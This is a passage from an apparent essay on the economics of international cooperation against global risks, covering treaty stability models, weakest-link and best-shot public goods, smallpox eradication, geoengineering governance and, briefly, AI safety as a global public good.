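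Within a country, the law can impose such a decision on everyone. Between countries, obeying national law only moves the curse to the level of nations, since the nation that thinks best of an initiative is the most likely to allow it. A vote among nations has a similar weakness. The paper imagines five countries able to carry out a geoengineering project. Four agree to accept the result of a vote, while the fifth wants to vote but intends to go ahead whatever the outcome. Voluntary restraint has worked in a smaller community. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to stop research that combined DNA from different organisms until they could discuss its safety, and they kept to the agreement until their conference at Asilomar, California, in February 1975.

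The strength of the curse depends heavily on how independent the governments' errors are. Governments that read the same scientific reports will tend to be wrong together, so twenty of them may behave more like three or four separate judges. This weakens the curse, but it also makes it less likely that any government will oppose a shared mistake.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an online reply to the paper, argues for letting the odd one out go ahead. Bostrom and colleagues concede that mavericks have often brought progress, and discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most colleagues with access presumably thought it wrong. They suspect that people remember the successes better than the failures. For an ordinary medical treatment, a permissive country may help everyone, because other countries can see what happens and decide whether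 to copy it. That defence fails when the mistake could be a catastrophe from which no one would recover.

The curse can also block a good rule. If a treaty takes effect only when every signatory ratifies it, the government that likes it least can stop it. Requiring unanimous consent for a dangerous activity keeps one state from wrongly going ahead alone, but the same requirement makes a good ban easier to block.

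### States with less to lose

A danger can reach every country but harm some more than others. Ryan (2026), in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, argues that an AI catastrophe would affect members of an alliance and outsiders alike. But Ryan also counts many developing countries among the most exposed to the biological and cyber risks of advanced AI, because their hospitals have little spare capacity and their essential services have weak defences against hacking.

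If one of the twenty states would lose 100 instead of 1,000, it will host anything that adds less than 5 percent to the risk. A firm needs only one such state. A country with good hospitals, large stocks of food or borders it can close might reasonably expect to come through a pandemic better than its neighbours. Its leaders, who make the decision, might expect to come through better than its people.

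The states most exposed to a risk are not necessarily the firmest in refusing to host the activity that creates it. A poor government has more to fear from an epidemic, but it may also need the income more. Ten million dollars in fees would matter far more to the budget of a small, poor country than to that of a rich one.

These differences shrink as the catastrophe gets worse. They could be large in a pandemic that killed 2 percent of the world's population. If a danger would kill everyone, no state would be safer to move to, and the hopeful argument is at its strongest. Even then, states would differ in size and in how likely they thought the danger was.

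### Dangers without a precedent

A government's exposure to a risk affects its decisions only if officials notice it. If they believe the risk is a tenth of its true size, they will accept ten times as much of it, so the 0.5 percent limit in the example becomes 5 percent.

The legal scholar Jonathan Wiener gives a reason to expect errors in that direction. In the familiar "tragedy of the commons", people ruin something they share, such as a fishery, because each gains by taking more. Societies can learn from that kind of loss and organise to prevent the next one. Wiener uses the phrase "tragedy of the uncommons" for rare catastrophes, which people misjudge and mismanage because they have no experience to learn from. Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *The Tragedy of the Uncommons*, a summary of a lecture by Wiener, lists three causes:

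- People judge a risk by how easily they can recall an example, so they overlook one that has never happened. Wiener calls this the unavailability heuristic.
- Concern does not grow in proportion to the number of possible victims, an effect called mass numbing.
- Penalties deter too little. A court cannot punish those responsible for a disaster that has destroyed the court.

Wiener adds that experts usually worry more than the public about such risks, whereas for familiar dangers it is often the other way round.

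The judge Richard Posner came to a similar view in the book *Catastrophe*. According to *Thinking about the indeterminate*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology, Posner thought that people can picture these disasters well enough, since films have shown them many, but cannot grasp their probability, especially without a historical record. Sunstein and Zeckhauser, in *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks*, point out that people may instead take excessive precautions once they have a vivid example in mind. Neglect could therefore end suddenly after a near miss or a smaller disaster, and a state that had been a haven could become strict within months.

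Experience does not always help, though. The Australian Treasury lecture points out that despite the warnings from SARS, H1N1, MERS, Ebola and Zika, many rich countries began 2020 without enough protective equipment or testing capacity for COVID-19.

A jurisdiction can also become a haven through neglect. Its government has never considered the danger, so it has not weighed 5 against 1 as in the twenty-state example. It has no rule because no one has proposed one, and a firm can move there without anyone having decided to allow the risk. This may be the easiest kind of haven to close, since the government does not yet depend on the income and might regulate once someone explained the danger.

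### How far self-interest reaches

Neglect is a failure to act on one's own interests, so it matters how strong those interests are. Shulman and Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that these interests are very strong, even leaving aside duties to foreigners and future generations. They use the method that American agencies already use to decide whether a road-safety measure is worth its price.

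They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, and consider a package of measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters. They estimate that the package would cost the United States less than $400 billion over ten years and would lower the risk of such a catastrophe in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. They then value the benefit as follows:

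1. With fewer than 9 billion people in the world, each American would have at least a 5 in 9 chance of dying in the catastrophe.
2. Lowering the risk by 0.1 points therefore saves about 181,500 American lives on average, out of a population of 330 million.
3. The lowest figure that the US Department of Transportation uses for the value of saving one life is $7 million, which makes the benefit $1.27 trillion.
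4. Treating the whole benefit as arriving in ten years' time, and discounting it by 7 percent a year, reduces it to $646 billion.

That is still well above $400 billion. Under assumptions they consider more realistic, including a 0.5-point fall in risk, the benefits are more than twenty times the cost. The fall in risk is their own judgment, and it is the weakest number in the calculation because no one can measure it. But the package would still pass the test if they had overestimated the fall by a third.

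A state can use the same arithmetic to work out how much benefit it should demand before it hosts something dangerous. If preventing 0.1 points of risk is worth $646 billion to the United States, then adding 0.1 points costs it $646 billion, or just under $2,000 per inhabitant. An American government that followed its own accounting rules would turn away almost any single laboratory or factory that added this much risk, though it might still accept a technology that promised trillions of dollars.

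For a small state the total is much lower, but the income from hosting a company does not shrink with the country's population. At the American value of a life, the extra risk would cost a country of 5 million people about $10 billion and Guernsey, with roughly 65,000 people, about $130 million. Guernsey expects more than that from the first three years of the minimum tax on multinationals, so the income from mobile companies can clearly outweigh the cost of the risk. Poorer countries usually place a lower monetary value on each life, which would reduce their costs further. The less conservative assumptions about the value of a life and the discount rate would raise all these costs about two and a half times without changing the pattern.

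A state's size also limits how much it will pay for protection. Shulman and Thornley consider a measure that costs $1 trillion and lowers the risk by 0.1 points. On their cautious figures, it is too expensive for the United States alone but worth buying for a group of countries that split the bill, if they can keep cooperating. For the country of 5 million, even the $400 billion package is forty times too expensive.

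Large states also don't reliably act in their own interest. Shulman and Thornley report that the United States spent about $3 billion on biosecurity in 2019 and that the COVID-19 pandemic did little to increase spending on preventing the next one. They attribute this to the difficulty of imagining such disasters and to politicians' incentives, since politicians would bear the burden of campaigning for protection and get little credit for preventing a catastrophe. So even though large states have a good self-interested reason to regulate a global danger, we can't safely predict that they all will.

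### What an exit costs those who stay

A global risk weakens the motive for exit, because a state that hosts the risky activity bears some of the danger itself. But each exit also does more harm to the states that keep the rule than it would if the risk were local.

When American battery recycling moved to Mexico, families near the American plants still got cleaner air. Suppose instead that one of the twenty states hosts the activity that adds 0.1 percent to the risk, and passes a rule that would cut this to 0.02 percent. If the firm complies, the state's expected loss falls from 1 to 0.2. If the firm moves to a state without the rule, the home state's expected loss stays at 1, and it loses its income of 5 without becoming any safer.

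The home state fares even worse if the new host's inspectors are weaker than the old host's were before the rule. If the added risk rises to 0.3 percent, the home state's expected loss rises to 3. Copeland and Taylor's *Trade and transboundary pollution* describes how this can happen with pollution that affects all countries alike. When dirty industries move to places with laxer rules, people in the countries they left may be exposed to more pollution than before. The effect could be extreme for biological dangers. Manfred Kohler's essay *The Need for Global Protections Against Existential Risks*, in The Regulatory Review, warns that too little action by a single state can greatly increase the cost to the others, or even make the danger impossible to control.

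The best rule for the home state depends on whether the hazard is local or global. A strict rule against a local hazard protects the people at home whether the firm complies or leaves. But if the hazard is global, a rule that cut the added risk only to 0.05 percent, but was cheap enough for the firm to stay, would make the home state safer than a stricter rule that drove the firm abroad.

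## How many holdouts a rule can bear

A climate treaty can work without Monaco, whereas the campaign to eradicate smallpox needed every country. Both aim at a global public good, but countries' contributions combine differently in each case.

Economists traditionally assumed that contributions to a public good add up. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, described two other possibilities. In the table, x₁ to xₙ are the efforts of n states, and X is the protection they all get.

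| How efforts combine | Protection | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | X = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ | Cutting greenhouse gases |
| Weakest link | X = the smallest of x₁ … xₙ | Eradicating a disease |
| Best shot | X = the largest of x₁ … xₙ | Deflecting an asteroid |

Scott Barrett's book *Why Cooperate?* uses the same three types, though Barrett calls the best shot a "single best effort". Anomaly describes the types as a spectrum from goods that need every country to goods that need only one.

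### When efforts add up

A tonne of carbon dioxide warms the planet equally wherever a factory emits it, so a climate rule can be judged by what happens to the world total:

fall in the total = share covered × cut within that share × (1 − leakage).

Suppose a treaty covers 80 percent of the world's emissions and halves its members' emissions, but a fifth of that cut is offset by rising emissions outside the treaty. The members cut 40 percent of the world total, but 8 points reappear elsewhere, so the total falls by 32 percent. The holdouts have weakened the rule, but most of its effect remains.

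Now suppose a member with 15 percent of the world's emissions leaves. Coverage drops to 65 percent, and total emissions fall by only 26 percent. Leakage may also rise, because dirty industry has another large economy to move to. If leakage reaches 30 percent, total emissions fall by only about 23 percent. A rule of this kind fails to reduce emissions only if leakage reaches 100 percent, which is far above most estimates for climate policy.

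A 32 percent fall in emissions may still be too small. Carbon dioxide accumulates in the air, so the remaining 68 percent would keep warming the planet. Even if every country kept its pledges and met its long-term net-zero target, the world would warm by at least 1.8°C, according to the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) report covered in SRM360's *UNEP Avoids SRM in Report on “Inevitable” Overshoot of 1.5°C*. But each fraction of a degree adds to the harm, so a partial treaty is worth having. A partial treaty may achieve little when catastrophe follows once an activity passes a certain threshold, and the cut is too small to keep the activity below it.

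### When one gap is enough

Vaccination protects the people who get it and also those around them, because the disease runs out of people to infect. Let R₀ be the number of people one patient would infect if nobody were immune. If a share p of the population is immune, each patient infects (1 − p)R₀ others, and the disease dies out once that number falls below one. The share a country has to immunise is therefore

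p* = 1 − 1/R₀.

In a population with no immunity, each polio case infects about 6 other people (R₀), so about 83 percent of people must be vaccinated to stop the spread (p*). Barrett's *Global Disease Eradication* defines eradication as reaching p* in every country where the disease is endemic, so even the country with the lowest vaccination rate has to reach it.

Suppose each polio patient would infect six others if no one were immune. If 99 countries of equal size immunise 95 percent of their people and one immunises 70 percent, the world average is almost 95 percent, far above what is needed to stop the virus. But in the last country each patient infects 0.3 × 6 = 1.8 others, so the virus survives there and can spread to other countries. Smallpox returned to Botswana from South Africa after Botswana had eliminated it.

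The smallpox campaign reached every country. By 1973 only five countries still had the disease, and health workers there concentrated on finding and containing outbreaks. Somalia recorded the last endemic case in 1977, and in May 1980, after two years of searching for further cases, the World Health Assembly declared smallpox eradicated. The Center for Global Development, a research group in Washington, puts the cost at $23 million a year from 1967 to 1979. The countries with smallpox paid about $200 million of the total, and international donors paid $98 million.

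Rich donors had a selfish reason to pay for smallpox eradication. A country that had eliminated the disease at home still had to vaccinate its people while the virus survived abroad, and the vaccine itself killed a few people in every million and made many others severely ill. CGD estimates that eradication now saves the United States the equivalent of its entire contribution every 26 days in vaccination and treatment costs.

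Some rules fail if a single state holds out. Hirshleifer (1983) found that such weakest-link goods suffer less from free-riding than goods that depend on the sum of contributions. A state that does less than the others lowers the protection for everyone, including itself, so it cannot free-ride on their efforts. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer 1985), which corrects the diagrams of the 1983 paper, shows two parties settling at the level that the less willing one prefers, because anything the other does beyond that is wasted. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer 1989) tested this with participants who contributed one after another. As the theory predicted, they free-rode least under the weakest-link rule and most under the best-shot rule.

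Barrett's model of disease is less reassuring, because the last country may have less reason to act than the first. As its neighbours eliminate the disease, fewer infections arrive from abroad, and its benefit from vaccinating shrinks. Suppose that eliminating the disease would cost the last country 10, save it 6, and save the others 100 in total. It will refuse, even though everyone would gain if the others paid it anything between 4 and 100. As Barrett (2007) points out in *The Smallpox Eradication Game*, some countries could not eliminate smallpox by themselves, so the campaign depended on outside help.

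That help nearly failed to arrive. The World Health Organization approved the first budget, $50,000 for each country that needed a programme, by only two votes. For the first seven years donors together gave less than $200,000 a year in cash, so most of the $98 million must have come later or in some other form. Barrett first estimated the campaign's benefits at about 90 times its cost and later at more than 400 times. On those figures free-riding should hardly have been a problem, yet money was short, which is a reason not to trust the theory too far. A payment also works only if the last government is willing to accept it.

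### When one state can protect everyone

If an asteroid were heading for Earth, one successful mission would save every country, and a second would add nothing. Anomaly gives this as an example of a good that a single nation may be able and willing to supply. If a mission costs 5 and an impact would cost a large state 20, that state gains 15 by launching alone, even if 190 others refuse to contribute.

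If two such states can launch, each would rather the other did it. Suppose they cannot confer, and each thinks the other has a 75 percent chance of launching. Launching is then worth 20 − 5 = 15, and waiting is worth 75 percent of 20, which is also 15, so neither has a clear reason to launch. If both do launch with that probability, the chance that neither does is 25 percent × 25 percent, or about 6 percent. The same calculation for ten capable states gives about 21 percent, so a rescue is less likely than with two, because each state relies on the other nine.

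Governments with years of warning could talk to one another and would surely do better than that, but the example shows why Hirshleifer expected free-riding to be worst for goods of this type. The states need an agreement on who launches and who pays, and most countries don't have to join it.

### When one actor can cause the catastrophe

Some activities, such as experiments on a dangerous virus, could lead to a worldwide disaster from a single site. If k independent actors each have a probability p of causing the disaster in a given year, the chance that at least one does so is

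1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

With ten actors at 2 percent each, the risk is about 18 percent a year. A rule that stops eight of them lowers it to about 4 percent, and one that stops nine lowers it to 2 percent. This looks much like a sum, since each actor that stops removes about two points of risk. The pattern changes when each actor is more dangerous:

| Chance of disaster per actor | Ten actors | Two actors | One actor |
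|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 18% | 4% | 2% |
| 20% | 89% | 36% | 20% |
| 50% | 99.9% | 75% | 50% |

In the bottom row, a rule that stops eight of the ten actors removes only a quarter of the risk, so the danger is close to a weakest-link problem. People who agree that one laboratory or company could cause a catastrophe may therefore still disagree about whether a partial rule is worth having, if they differ on how likely each one is to cause one.

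Risk also accumulates over time under a partial rule. A single holdout that runs a 2 percent risk each year for ten years creates a total risk of about 18 percent, the same as ten such actors in one year. The rule still helps a great deal, because ten actors over ten years would create a total risk of about 87 percent. But it only postpones much of the danger, so the members need to use the delay to make the activity safer or bring in the last holdout.

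All these figures assume that the work stops where the rule applies. Suppose that each of ten states has one laboratory, and nine of the states ban the work. If all nine laboratories move to the tenth state and carry on as before, there are still ten laboratories and the risk is back at 18 percent. If the tenth state's inspectors are overstretched and the risk at each laboratory rises to 3 percent, the total is 26 percent, which is worse than with no rule. If only four of the nine move and the other five stop the work, the risk is just under 10 percent. The k in the formula counts separate sources of danger, so it can stay the same even when the number of holdout states falls.

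### Why counting signatures misleads

Most countries cannot carry out the most demanding dangerous activities, so their signatures on a ban change little at first. If five of the world's 200 states were capable of some activity, and each had a 2 percent chance a year of causing a disaster, the total risk would be 9.6 percent a year. If every state except four of those five signed a ban, 98 percent of states would be members, but the risk would fall only to 7.8 percent. If only the five signed, 2.5 percent of states would be members and the risk would end, as long as nobody else acquired the ability.

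That condition matters because a company can bring the ability into a state that lacks it. A country with no biologists of its own can still host a foreign laboratory, just as Mexico hosted an American asbestos firm. Whether a holdout without the ability is harmless therefore depends on how easily the equipment and people can move there. It may be worth asking such a state to sign while it has nothing to give up, since it will demand more in return once it has income to lose.

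A poor state that cannot build a dangerous technology leaves only a minor gap in a ban on it. With smallpox, lack of ability had the opposite effect. The virus could spread without any technical skill in the host country, and it lasted longest in the countries least able to run a vaccination programme. A poor state that cannot vaccinate may therefore allow a disease to persist.

### The free driver

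Solar geoengineering means cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight back into space, most likely by using aircraft to release fine particles in the stratosphere. Volcanoes do this naturally, and the 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo cooled the Earth's surface by about half a degree for a year or two. *A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities* (Weitzman, 2015) cites estimates that an artificial version might cost around $8 billion a year. At that price, a determined country with a medium-sized economy could pay for it alone, if nobody stopped it.

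Weitzman, an economist, called this a "free-driver" problem. Cutting emissions costs so much that each state wants others to do it, and the world gets too little. A sunshade costs so little that any state can put one up, and the world may get too much. If state i would like an amount xᵢ of cooling, and no state can undo what another has done, the amount everyone gets is

y = the largest of x₁ … xₙ.

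Blocking sunlight also follows the best-shot formula. But while everyone wants the asteroid gone, states may disagree about how much sunlight to block. Weitzman coined the word "gob" for something that is good for some and bad for others.

Five states of equal population might want 0, 1, 2, 3 and 6 units of cooling. Following Weitzman, we count each unit too much as three times as bad as each unit too little, because too much cooling may be more dangerous. With no rule, the fifth state supplies 6 units, which exceeds what the other four want by a combined 18 units, a loss of 54. A complete ban leaves the five a combined 12 units short, a loss of 12. The best amount is 1 unit, with a loss of 11. In this example, a ban therefore does almost as well as the best amount and far better than letting the state that wants the most cooling decide. With other numbers, a ban could be worse than having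 no rule.

In the unilateralist's curse, described by Bostrom and colleagues, the state keenest to act also decides the outcome, but because of errors of judgment. The free driver may have judged everything correctly and simply want a cooler planet than its neighbours do. Sharing scientific evidence would help with the curse but would not resolve this conflict of interest.

Weitzman proposes a vote weighted by population, in which three-quarters must agree to increase the cooling but one-quarter is enough to reduce it. In the example, four of the five states would vote to go from 0 to 1 unit, enough to pass, but only three would vote to go on to 2. The rule reaches the best amount without payments between states, but only because the model assumes that each unit of error harms every state equally. The assumption that the fifth state would obey is harder to justify, and Weitzman admits that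 the proposal is almost surely naive.

A free driver may also have less freedom to act than the low price of geoengineering suggests. The Salata Institute's *Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?* (2026) reports Harvard research that found rogue players unlikely to take control of the Earth's temperature. One reason for doubt is that the particles need constant renewal. A state acting alone would have to keep its aircraft flying for as long as it wanted the cooling, which would give other governments plenty of time to respond with sanctions or force. But stopping the flights abruptly would make temperatures rebound sharply, so interrupting a state that had already started might be dangerous.

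Governments have not settled who may decide about climate cooling. *Planetary Power* (Lazard, 2026) notes that the UN Environment Assembly has considered two resolutions on it and adopted neither. The UN Scientific Advisory Board finds no comprehensive international framework for research or use. *Who decides?* (2026), from ARIA, a British government agency that funds research in the field, describes two studies of how negotiations might go. In these studies, strategic competition and sovereignty tended to matter more than the climate, and the negotiators often overlooked the scientists.

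Scholars also disagree about research. UNEP's *Working Paper on Solar Radiation Modification* (2026) recommends limited research under globally coordinated oversight, although UNEP does not consider the technology a viable response to climate change. The University of Amsterdam's *Precaution means non-use* (2026) reports that an international group of legal, social and natural scientists wants a commitment not to develop the technology, test it outdoors or use it. They argue that only full-scale use could show what the technology does, and by then people would be living with the consequences. Such a ban would work only if every state able to deploy the technology complied, whereas an emissions treaty can lose several members and still slow warming.

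### Where AI safety fits

AI safety does not belong to any single type. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, assign different parts of it to each:

- Common standards for assessing AI systems are a sum, like the controls on chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Broad participation matters here partly because developers might otherwise move to places with lighter rules, which the paper calls "regulatory flight".
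- Basic safety measures and monitoring are a weakest link, because unsafe development in any one place could endanger everyone.
- Research breakthroughs, such as a way to prove mathematically that a system will behave as intended, are a best shot. One team could make the discovery and the rest of the world could use it.

The classification is useful, but its categories can overlap. A breakthrough protects people only if developers adopt it. Discovering a safety technique is a best-shot problem, because one laboratory can do it for everyone. Adoption is a weakest-link problem, because a single developer that finds the technique too expensive may go on building dangerous systems without it. Blomquist and colleagues add that safety research often makes AI systems more capable as well, so a state may keep a discovery from its rivals even when sharing it would make everyone safer.

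The weakest-link label should also be applied more narrowly. Blomquist and colleagues apply it to every jurisdiction where AI systems are built or used, but they observe that most risks may originate in a handful of countries. If the danger is that a company loses control of a frontier model, the holdouts that matter are those with enough specialised chips to train one. Many more jurisdictions have the computing power to run a model that anyone can download, and any of them could be a holdout that matters if the danger is misuse. A treaty among a few leading states might therefore contain the risk of losing control but do little about misuse.

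Many safety measures probably lie between a sum and a weakest link. Hirshleifer's 1985 correction gives a formula for these cases that ranks contributions from smallest to largest and gives each rank its own weight. Suppose three states put 2, 6 and 10 units of effort into monitoring AI misuse, and the weights are 1, ½ and ¼. The total protection is 2 + 3 + 2.5 = 7.5. An extra unit of effort from the state doing the least adds 1 to that total, while an extra unit from the state doing the most adds only ¼. The state doing the most would therefore do better to spend its next unit helping the one doing the least.

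## Why states leave the cost of protection to others

In the two-country dilemma, each government either acts or does nothing. Real governments also decide how much to do and whether to join a treaty whose terms depend on who else joins. Scott Barrett modeled both decisions in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), and economists still use his model as a starting point. He concluded that when many countries share a problem, a treaty that nobody can enforce will do little better than no treaty.

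### A treaty without an enforcer

FAO sets out a simple version of the model, in which N identical countries share a pollution problem. Each country i makes an effort qᵢ to cut pollution, and Q is the sum of all their efforts. A country's net benefit is

wQ − cqᵢ²/2.

The first term is what the country gains from everyone's effort, at a rate of w per unit. The second is the cost of its own effort. Because that effort is squared, each unit costs more than the one before, and the next unit costs about cqᵢ.

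FAO's example has ten countries, with w = 10 and c = 0.25.

1. Without an agreement, each country adds effort until the next unit costs as much as that country alone gains from it. This happens when cq = w, so q = w/c = 40. Total effort is 400, and each country gets 10 × 400 − 0.25 × 40²/2 = 3,800.
2. If all ten act as one, each counts the benefit of its effort to all ten. It stops when cq = Nw, which makes q = 400. Total effort is 4,000, and each country gets 20,000.
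3. If only m countries sign a treaty, they count the benefits to one another but not to outsiders. Each member makes an effort of mw/c, or 40m, while each outsider continues to make an effort of 40.

A treaty is stable if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining. This means that each member does at least as well as it would outside a treaty with one member fewer, and each outsider does at least as well as it would inside a treaty with one member more.

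| Members | Each member gets | Each outsider gets | World total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 3,800 | 38,000 |
| 2 | 4,000 | 4,600 | 44,800 |
| 3 | 4,600 | 6,200 | 57,200 |
| 4 | 5,600 | 8,600 | 74,000 |
| 5 | 7,000 | 11,800 | 94,000 |
| 8 | 13,600 | 26,200 | 161,200 |
| 9 | 16,600 | 32,600 | 182,000 |
| 10 | 20,000 | – | 200,000 |

When the treaty has three members, a state outside it gets 6,200. That state would get 5,600 as the fourth member, so it stays out. Each of the three members gets 4,600 whether it stays or leaves, so the treaty only just holds. The treaty raises the world total from 38,000 to 57,200. Full cooperation would raise it to 200,000, so the treaty achieves about 12 percent of the possible gain.

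Every country would rather be one of the seven outsiders than one of the three members, and the model does not determine which three will sign. FAO points out that this is less puzzling when countries differ, because some gain more than others from joining.

### Why leaving costs so little

When one of m members leaves, its own effort falls from mw/c to w/c. Each of the others now has one partner fewer to consider, so it reduces its effort by w/c. Total effort falls by 2(m − 1)w/c, and the country that left loses w times that amount. In return it saves (m² − 1)w²/2c in costs. Staying pays as long as

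2(m − 1) ≥ (m² − 1)/2,

which simplifies to m ≤ 3. Both w and c cancel out, so in this version a treaty cannot hold more than three members however serious the problem is.

When a country leaves a treaty, the protection it loses grows in proportion to the number of members, but the costs it saves grow with the square of that number. In a treaty of all ten countries, a country that left would lose 7,200 in protection and save 19,800 in costs. The other nine could threaten to abandon the treaty if anyone left. But doing so would reduce what each of them gets from 16,600 to 3,800, so a government that wanted to leave would have little reason to believe the threat.

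The limit of three holds however many countries there are, so a treaty achieves a smaller share of the possible gain as the number of countries grows. A treaty of three achieves 45 percent of the possible gain among five countries and 0.03 percent among 200.

The number three comes from this formula. Other versions that FAO lists give treaties with anywhere from no members to every country. Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Co-operation*, found that even three countries cannot sustain cooperation on some problems, while 200 can on others. But a treaty of 200 could sustain itself only if cooperation brought small gains, because states would then do most of the work anyway and save little by leaving.

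FAO's *International environmental agreements reconsidered* compares these results with real treaties. In 1911 the United States, Russia, Japan and Britain (on behalf of Canada) agreed to stop hunting fur seals at sea, which had nearly wiped them out. The United States and Russia, where the seals bred, compensated the other two with a share of the pelts. If a member broke the rules and the four could not agree on a remedy, any of them could end the whole treaty with nine months' notice. With only four countries, that threat was believable, and the treaty worked. By contrast, the International Plant Protection Convention had 81 members, but its requirements were so weak that countries had little reason to join.

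The Montreal Protocol seems to be an exception because it had many members and strict rules. FAO argues that states wanted to protect the ozone layer anyway. In 1988 the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the protocol would cost the United States $21 billion and bring it $3,575 billion in benefits, or $1,373 billion if no other country acted. Anomaly instead credits the protocol's trade sanctions. FAO's explanation is convincing for the United States, but the figures don't show whether poorer countries would have acted alone. They also imply a large gain from cooperation, since other countries' participation was worth over $2 trillion to the United States.

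### Demanding treaties and mild ones

In Barrett's model, members value a benefit to another member as highly as a benefit to themselves. That makes the treaty demanding, and it keeps countries out. Harstad (2024), in *On International Cooperation*, a survey of research on climate agreements, considers a milder treaty whose members count one another's benefits at only a share s of their full value. A treaty can then hold up to

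m = 1 + 2/s

members. When s is 1, the limit is three again. When s is 2/9, all ten countries will join.

Under Harstad's rule, each member of the mild treaty in the ten-country example makes an effort of 120, the same as each member of the demanding three-country treaty. Members of the mild treaty give less weight to each partner, but each has nine partners instead of two. The world total rises to 102,000, achieving about 40 percent of the possible gain, compared with 12 percent under the demanding treaty.

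Mild terms help only if they attract more members. If the same three countries would sign whatever the terms, a mild treaty would raise each member's benefit by about 300, and a demanding one by 800. Harstad therefore finds that a broad, shallow treaty is better when many important countries are undecided, and a narrow, deep one is better when a core group will take part regardless. Both kinds achieve little when there are very many countries. Among 200 countries, the mild treaty would achieve about 2 percent of the possible gain, compared with 0.03 percent for the demanding one.

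### What might hold a larger group together

Barrett's basic model leaves out several things that could make states cooperate more, including the fact that they deal with each other year after year. Suppose all ten countries cooperate fully and agree that if anyone cheats, they will all go back to acting alone. A country that cheats gets 36,200 in the first year instead of 20,000, a gain of 16,200. In every later year it gets 3,800 instead of 20,000, a loss of 16,200. It will therefore keep cooperating as long as it values next year's payoff at least half as much as this year's, which any normal government does.

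That result is much more hopeful, but it relies on quick detection and a believable threat. The "year" in this calculation is the time the others take to notice and respond. At an interest rate of 5 percent, a benefit loses half its present value in about fourteen years, so cheating would be worthwhile if the response took longer than that. The threat is also weakened because, as already described, the countries that carry it out hurt themselves. Barrett's 1994 paper includes a second model with repeated dealings, which allows only punishments that the members would not later agree to call off. In that model too, a treaty among many countries achieved little.

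Finus (2004), in *International Cooperation to Resolve International Pollution Problems*, distinguishes two kinds of free-riding: staying out of a treaty, and joining but breaking its terms. Harstad thinks the second is probably harder to prevent, because a state that cheats benefits from the others' full effort until they find out. Barrett (1998) concluded the opposite, that the real limit on cooperation is getting states to join. Canada withdrew from the Kyoto Protocol in 2011 after finding its target too costly. This case supports Barrett's view, since a state that can legally leave has no need to cheat.

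In Barrett's model, a country that leaves a treaty assumes that everyone else will stay, but a government might think further ahead. Harstad describes research that drops this assumption and supposes that countries can leave but never return. In the ten-country example, a member of a treaty of five gets 7,000 and would get 8,600 if it left and the other four stayed. But a treaty of four is too large to be stable, so another country would leave, and the first would end up with 6,200. It therefore stays. By the same reasoning, a treaty of eight is also stable, and it would achieve 76 percent of the possible gain. The assumption that countries can never return is weak, however, because governments change and treaties usually let countries rejoin.

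Longer commitments can help too. A country that has already built wind farms can cut emissions cheaply, so the others will press it to accept a deeper cut at the next negotiation. Expecting this, it builds fewer beforehand. A long treaty delays that negotiation. Harstad and Marco Battaglini showed that this underinvestment can also discourage free-riding. If a country they expected to join stays out, the others may sign only a short treaty in the hope that it will join the next one. They invest little in the meantime, and the absent country suffers from their higher emissions. In some conditions this supports treaties with many more than three members. Other economists found that the effect disappears if the timing of investments prevents the underinvestment.

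Differences between countries usually make treaties smaller, because those with least to gain stay out. Payments can bring them in, as the share of pelts did for Japan and Canada, but the payers must be committed to staying. In the ten-country example, three members would gain a combined 3,000 if a fourth joined, and the fourth would lose only 600. The three could easily cover that loss. But each would then have 5,400, and could get 6,200 by leaving while the other three carried on. If the original three bound themselves to stay, they could afford to pay up to four others to join. However, a country that would have joined for nothing may hold out for money if it thinks it could be paid.

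Governments may also care about fairness or about people elsewhere. Harstad reports that altruism makes treaties larger if it affects the decision to join, but can make them smaller if it affects how much members do. Treaties can shrink because countries have less reason to stay if the other members would not reduce their effort when one leaves. In Barrett's model, that reduction accounts for half of the protection a country loses by leaving, and if the others kept up their effort out of altruism, not even a two-country treaty would hold.

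States can also form several treaties instead of one. In the ten-country example, three treaties with three members each would triple the gain, to about 36 percent. Harstad cites work showing that two regional climate agreements can leave every country better off than one global agreement.

### From Kyoto to Paris

The Kyoto Protocol was fairly demanding by the standards of climate diplomacy. Its targets were legally binding, and 37 countries had commitments to limit their emissions. That is many more than the three the theory predicts, and economists have called the gap between such treaties and the theory the "paradox of international agreements".

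Part of the explanation is that the 37 countries did not decide independently, because European Union countries cannot easily stay out of a treaty that the rest of the Union joins. Another explanation, from Finus, is that Kyoto required little more than its members would have done out of self-interest. The few studies that had measured the effects of such treaties found the same for the original Montreal Protocol and for two European agreements on sulphur pollution.

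This defence of the theory is plausible, but it makes the theory hard to disprove, because both a small treaty and a large but shallow one would confirm it. To test it properly, researchers would have to know what each country would have done without the treaty, and they can only estimate that. Harstad also points out that there have been only two main climate agreements to learn from.

The Kyoto Protocol shows how fairness can conflict with keeping costs down. Rich countries' original targets for cutting emissions were similar: 8 percent for the European Union, 7 percent for the United States, and 6 percent for Japan and Canada. Similar targets look fair, but these countries' costs differed widely. Developing countries had no targets, although Finus argues that cuts would have been cheaper in countries such as China, which used energy inefficiently. Asking poorer countries to pay for most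 of the cuts would have seemed unjust, but exempting them gave President Bush his reason for refusing the treaty. Rich countries could in principle have resolved this by paying for cuts in poor ones, but it is hard to persuade voters to support such payments on a large scale.

The Paris Agreement took the milder approach. Nearly every country joined, and each chooses its own target, which is not legally binding. Harstad suggests that this approach suited the 2010s better than the 1990s. By then, several developing countries had become major economies whose participation mattered, and some of the rich countries that had accepted Kyoto's binding limits no longer wanted them.

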